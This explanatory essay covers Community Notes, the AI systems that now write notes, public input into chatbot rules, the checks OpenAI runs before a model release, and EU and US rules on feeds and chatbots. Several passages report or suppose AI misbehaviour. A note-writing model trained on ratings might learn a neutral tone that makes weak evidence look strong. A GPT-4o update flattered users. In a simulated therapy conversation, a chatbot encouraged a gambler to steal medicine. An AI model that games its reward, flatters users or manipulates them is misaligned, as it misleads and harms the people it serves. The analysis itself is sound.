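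*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable test because a note's author can link to plenty of good medical evidence, so the result may not hold for notes about a battle that began an hour ago. Also, raters judge whether a note is helpful, and agreement between opposing camps is only a proxy for truth. If both camps share a false belief, a note that repeats it can pass.

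### Slow notes and missing notes

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, also cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But according to studies that Laprevotte cites, notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, total engagement falls by only about 9%. This may help explain why another study Laprevotte cites found that introducing Community Notes had little effect on overall engagement with misinformation.

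Estimates of the delay vary with what researchers measure. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that notes receiving a verdict between September 2025 and March 2026 typically got it in about six hours. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, cites an average of 26 hours for notes up to January 2025 in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026). A few very slow notes can raise an average well above the typical delay.

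X never reaches a decision on most notes. Of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, it displayed 91,670, or 10.7%. Many of the others had good ratings, but too few to be displayed. Among older notes in this group, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

Laprevotte proposes displaying a note if its evidence is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already displayed. His rule compares support and opposition on each side, the number of raters on each side, and how many of those raters hold strong views. The note must also still qualify after one more strongly negative rating. In his replay of X's data, the rule added 35,945 notes to those X displayed, an increase of 39%.

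To judge the extra notes, he used ratings that X had requested from people at random. Ordinary raters come across a note because the post reached their feed, so many already have a view of the post's author or subject. Random requests reduce this bias. The randomly chosen raters found 85.8% of the added notes helpful, compared with 90.8% of all the notes X displayed. The rule would give readers many more notes, but they would be slightly less helpful on average.

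### Can people game it?

Fake accounts can win a simple vote by outnumbering everyone else. Bridging makes this harder because the accounts must also appear to disagree with each other. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attack by a coordinated group and found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the display threshold. The simulation covered only the core formula, without X's other protections against abuse. The team, which includes X employees, says X has since added further defences.

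Groups can also try to suppress notes. Laprevotte estimates that one established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the present system, but only 5.6% if X added his rule. But five accounts could then get 17.7% of their chosen notes displayed, up from 4.0%. Displaying notes on less evidence makes them harder to suppress but easier to promote, so X would have to decide whether it is worse to wrongly hide notes or wrongly display them.

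Even without cheating, a few people have a lot of influence. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that a small number of contributors did a large share of the writing and rating. The most prolific author wrote repeatedly about cryptocurrency and always linked to the same website. Newcomers are also easily discouraged. According to research that Laprevotte cites, people were far more likely to write again if X had displayed their first note.

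### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes. Human volunteers still rate these notes, and X chooses which to display using the same formula it uses for human-written notes. R Street Institute counted 31,464 AI notes in the first seven months, 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of the human ones.

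By June 2026, a single AI writer built by X's own team produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. It selects posts to annotate, drafts several versions of each note, and discards those it predicts raters will dislike. It then monitors the ratings of the rest and deletes any note whose first few ratings are poor. Miller and colleagues report that the AI writer used only 22% of volunteers' ratings, and that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the first year of AI writing.

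The ratings began as a way to choose between notes, but X now also uses them as a reward signal to train a model that writes notes. The model may learn to find better sources, or to use a neutral tone that makes weak evidence look strong. The ratings can't distinguish these cases if raters don't check the links. Miller and colleagues measured success by whether raters found notes helpful, which is also what the model is trained to achieve. An independent check of accuracy would be more informative, but most of the evidence on accuracy predates AI writers.

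Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The estimated advantage among right-leaning raters was only about 0.01, so a simple average across all raters would hide the difference between groups.

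Some posts are also less likely to get a note. X's writer looks for posts on which users have requested a note and skips those predicted to reach too few people, since a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear. This saves volunteers' time, but a false rumour in a small language community may never attract enough requests or raters, even if everyone in that community reads it.

### One line of disagreement

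The model represents each rater's viewpoint as a single number. In the United States, this number mostly tracks left and right. Elsewhere, the deepest divisions may follow religion, caste or ethnicity, and several may matter at once. The Oversight Board warns that the algorithm could then look for agreement across the wrong division. One expert it consulted pointed out that the algorithm will look for agreement between a football star's fans and his critics if he is what raters in a country mostly disagree about. A note that insults a minority could pass if both groups like it.

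X could add a second number. Wojcik and colleagues tried this in 2022 and found that it barely improved predictions, but their raters were all American. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) has since fitted a version with two viewpoints to X's public data. More dimensions can represent more kinds of disagreement, but they need more ratings per person, which small communities lack.

### Meta's version and the other imitators

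Meta adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and ended its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States. TikTok and YouTube have tried similar schemes. In September 2026 Meta began tests in 16 Latin American countries. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, people there can sign up, but Meta won't display notes or phase out fact-checkers until it is confident the system works.

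Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors to Community Notes and over 50,000 notes, or about one note for every 28 contributors. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, argues that these numbers are weak evidence of whether the scheme works. A more direct test is whether false posts get notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 20.5% of those on X but only 3.0% of those on Instagram. Meta replied that its scheme is newer than X's and that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its American fact-checking programme. Meta could be labelling more posts overall but few of those AFP checked if its volunteers mostly write about other things.

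Outsiders can study X's scheme in detail because X publishes its code, notes and ratings. Meta gave the Oversight Board only summary figures, in confidence. One public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) complained that neither Meta nor TikTok published data on contributors.

The Board advised Meta to leave out countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies until it could show that it protects contributors' identities. It also advised Meta to wait where it can't support the local languages. In *Community Notes PAO*, Meta committed to implementing the advice "in part". Its 16 test countries include Nicaragua and Venezuela, where governments have jailed journalists. Notes work in six languages, including Spanish and Portuguese but not Guaraní, which most Paraguayans speak. Ordinary users can like or dislike a note, but only contributors' ratings affect whether it appears.

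### Asking the public about a model's rules

AI companies have used similar methods to write rules for chatbots. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. In this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups.

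Polis sorted participants into groups by how they voted. The researchers then favoured support across groups over total support, as Community Notes does. They scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. With two groups of equal size, a statement that 95% of one group and 40% of the other support scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 65% of each group supports scores 0.42 and ranks higher, although slightly fewer people support it overall.

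The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each set. Both models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. However, the method dropped statements that divided the groups, so Anthropic still had to decide what its chatbot should do about them.

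For its collective alignment project (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious requests, then compared their rankings with its existing Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and held back others, including ones that would have allowed more tailored political content.

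In both projects the company chose the questions and had the final say. The samples were also too small to represent minorities well. With 1,000 randomly chosen people, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 3 percentage points. For a group that makes up 2% of the sample, the margin is about 22 points, so the company would learn very little about what that group wants.

### What can stop a release

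Once a company has rules, it has to check that each new model follows them. Before the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI already used several kinds of checks, and each could catch different problems:

| Check | What it can stop | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | An update that does worse on a skill the company measures | Any behaviour without a test |
| Safety tests | An update that helps a malicious user do harm | A chatbot that harms a well-meaning user by agreeing with her |
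| Expert testers | An update that seems wrong in conversation, if managers listen | Problems that take weeks to appear |
| A/B test | An update that users rate lower or use less | Harm that users enjoy, or that affects few of them |
| User reports | The rest of a rollout | Harm that happens before enough people complain |

These checks didn't have equal power. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned deliberate misuse. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Expert testers could only advise, as the April release showed.

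An A/B test that compares average satisfaction can approve an update that a small group of users hates. Suppose an update raises satisfaction by 1 point for 98% of users and lowers it by 30 points for the other 2%. The average rises by 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38 points, so the update passes. A company could also require that no identifiable group be much worse off, much as the bridging rules do. But it would need enough data on each group, and people who stop using the product during the test leave no further ratings.

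OpenAI's promise to let concerns about behaviour block a release gives more power to expert testers, employees who know the Model Spec thoroughly. They can notice a change in tone that no metric captures, but they are not typical users and may not notice how a model treats a lonely teenager. OpenAI still makes the final decision. In its account of the failure, it says interpreting user feedback correctly is "ultimately our responsibility".

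### European law on feeds and manipulation

The European Union's Digital Services Act limits how far platforms can leave such decisions to engagement. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors their recommender systems use. Under Article 38, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, so that version can't use a person's own clicks and viewing time to build their feed. Few people may choose it, since most users leave the default in place.

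Articles 34 and 35 require the same services to assess and reduce serious risks from their systems, including risks to elections, children and mental health. The companies write these assessments themselves, though independent auditors must review their compliance.

The European Commission has applied these rules to engagement. TikTok Lite, a version of the video app, gave users points for watching and liking videos. This made the feedback less informative, since users could like a video just to earn points. After the Commission opened a case, TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU, and its commitment to do so became binding in August 2024. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app breached the Act through addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and its personalised recommender. Such a finding is a formal accusation, which the company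 can contest before any final decision.

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some kinds of manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers AI systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation.

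The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objective. This matters for systems trained on feedback, because a chatbot can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. But the ban's other conditions are hard to prove. In simulated therapy conversations run by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot encouraged a gambler to steal medicine, which would be a strong case for applying the ban. It would be much harder to apply the ban to a feed that slowly changes someone's politics, since a regulator would have to show what that person would otherwise have decided and what significant harm followed.

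### American rules on feeds and companions

New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 regulates the use of implicit feedback more directly. It restricts feeds that use information about users under 18 or their devices to select posts, unless a parent consents. Its main requirements take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules.

California's SB 243 has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The original bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, but legislators removed that part. The law therefore leaves developers free to use conversation length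 as a training signal.

### Consent to training

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis before it can learn from conversations. One basis is consent, and another is legitimate interest, which lets a company process personal data without asking first if its need is genuine and people's rights don't outweigh it. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interest could cover training AI models in some cases. People can object, but only if they know their data is being used. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive.

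Rating an answer can override a user's choice to opt out of training. In 2025 OpenAI let people opt out, but if they then rated an answer, the company could train on the whole conversation. Someone who gives a thumbs-down to a poor answer about her divorce may not realise that she has also let OpenAI train on everything she wrote before it.

The choice of default also affects whose conversations are in the data. By default, OpenAI trains on conversations from personal accounts but not business ones, so its data overrepresents homework and personal advice and underrepresents office work. People who opt out may also differ from those who don't, for example by discussing more sensitive subjects. Reweighting the remaining conversations could correct some of these imbalances, but not for a group in which everyone opts out.
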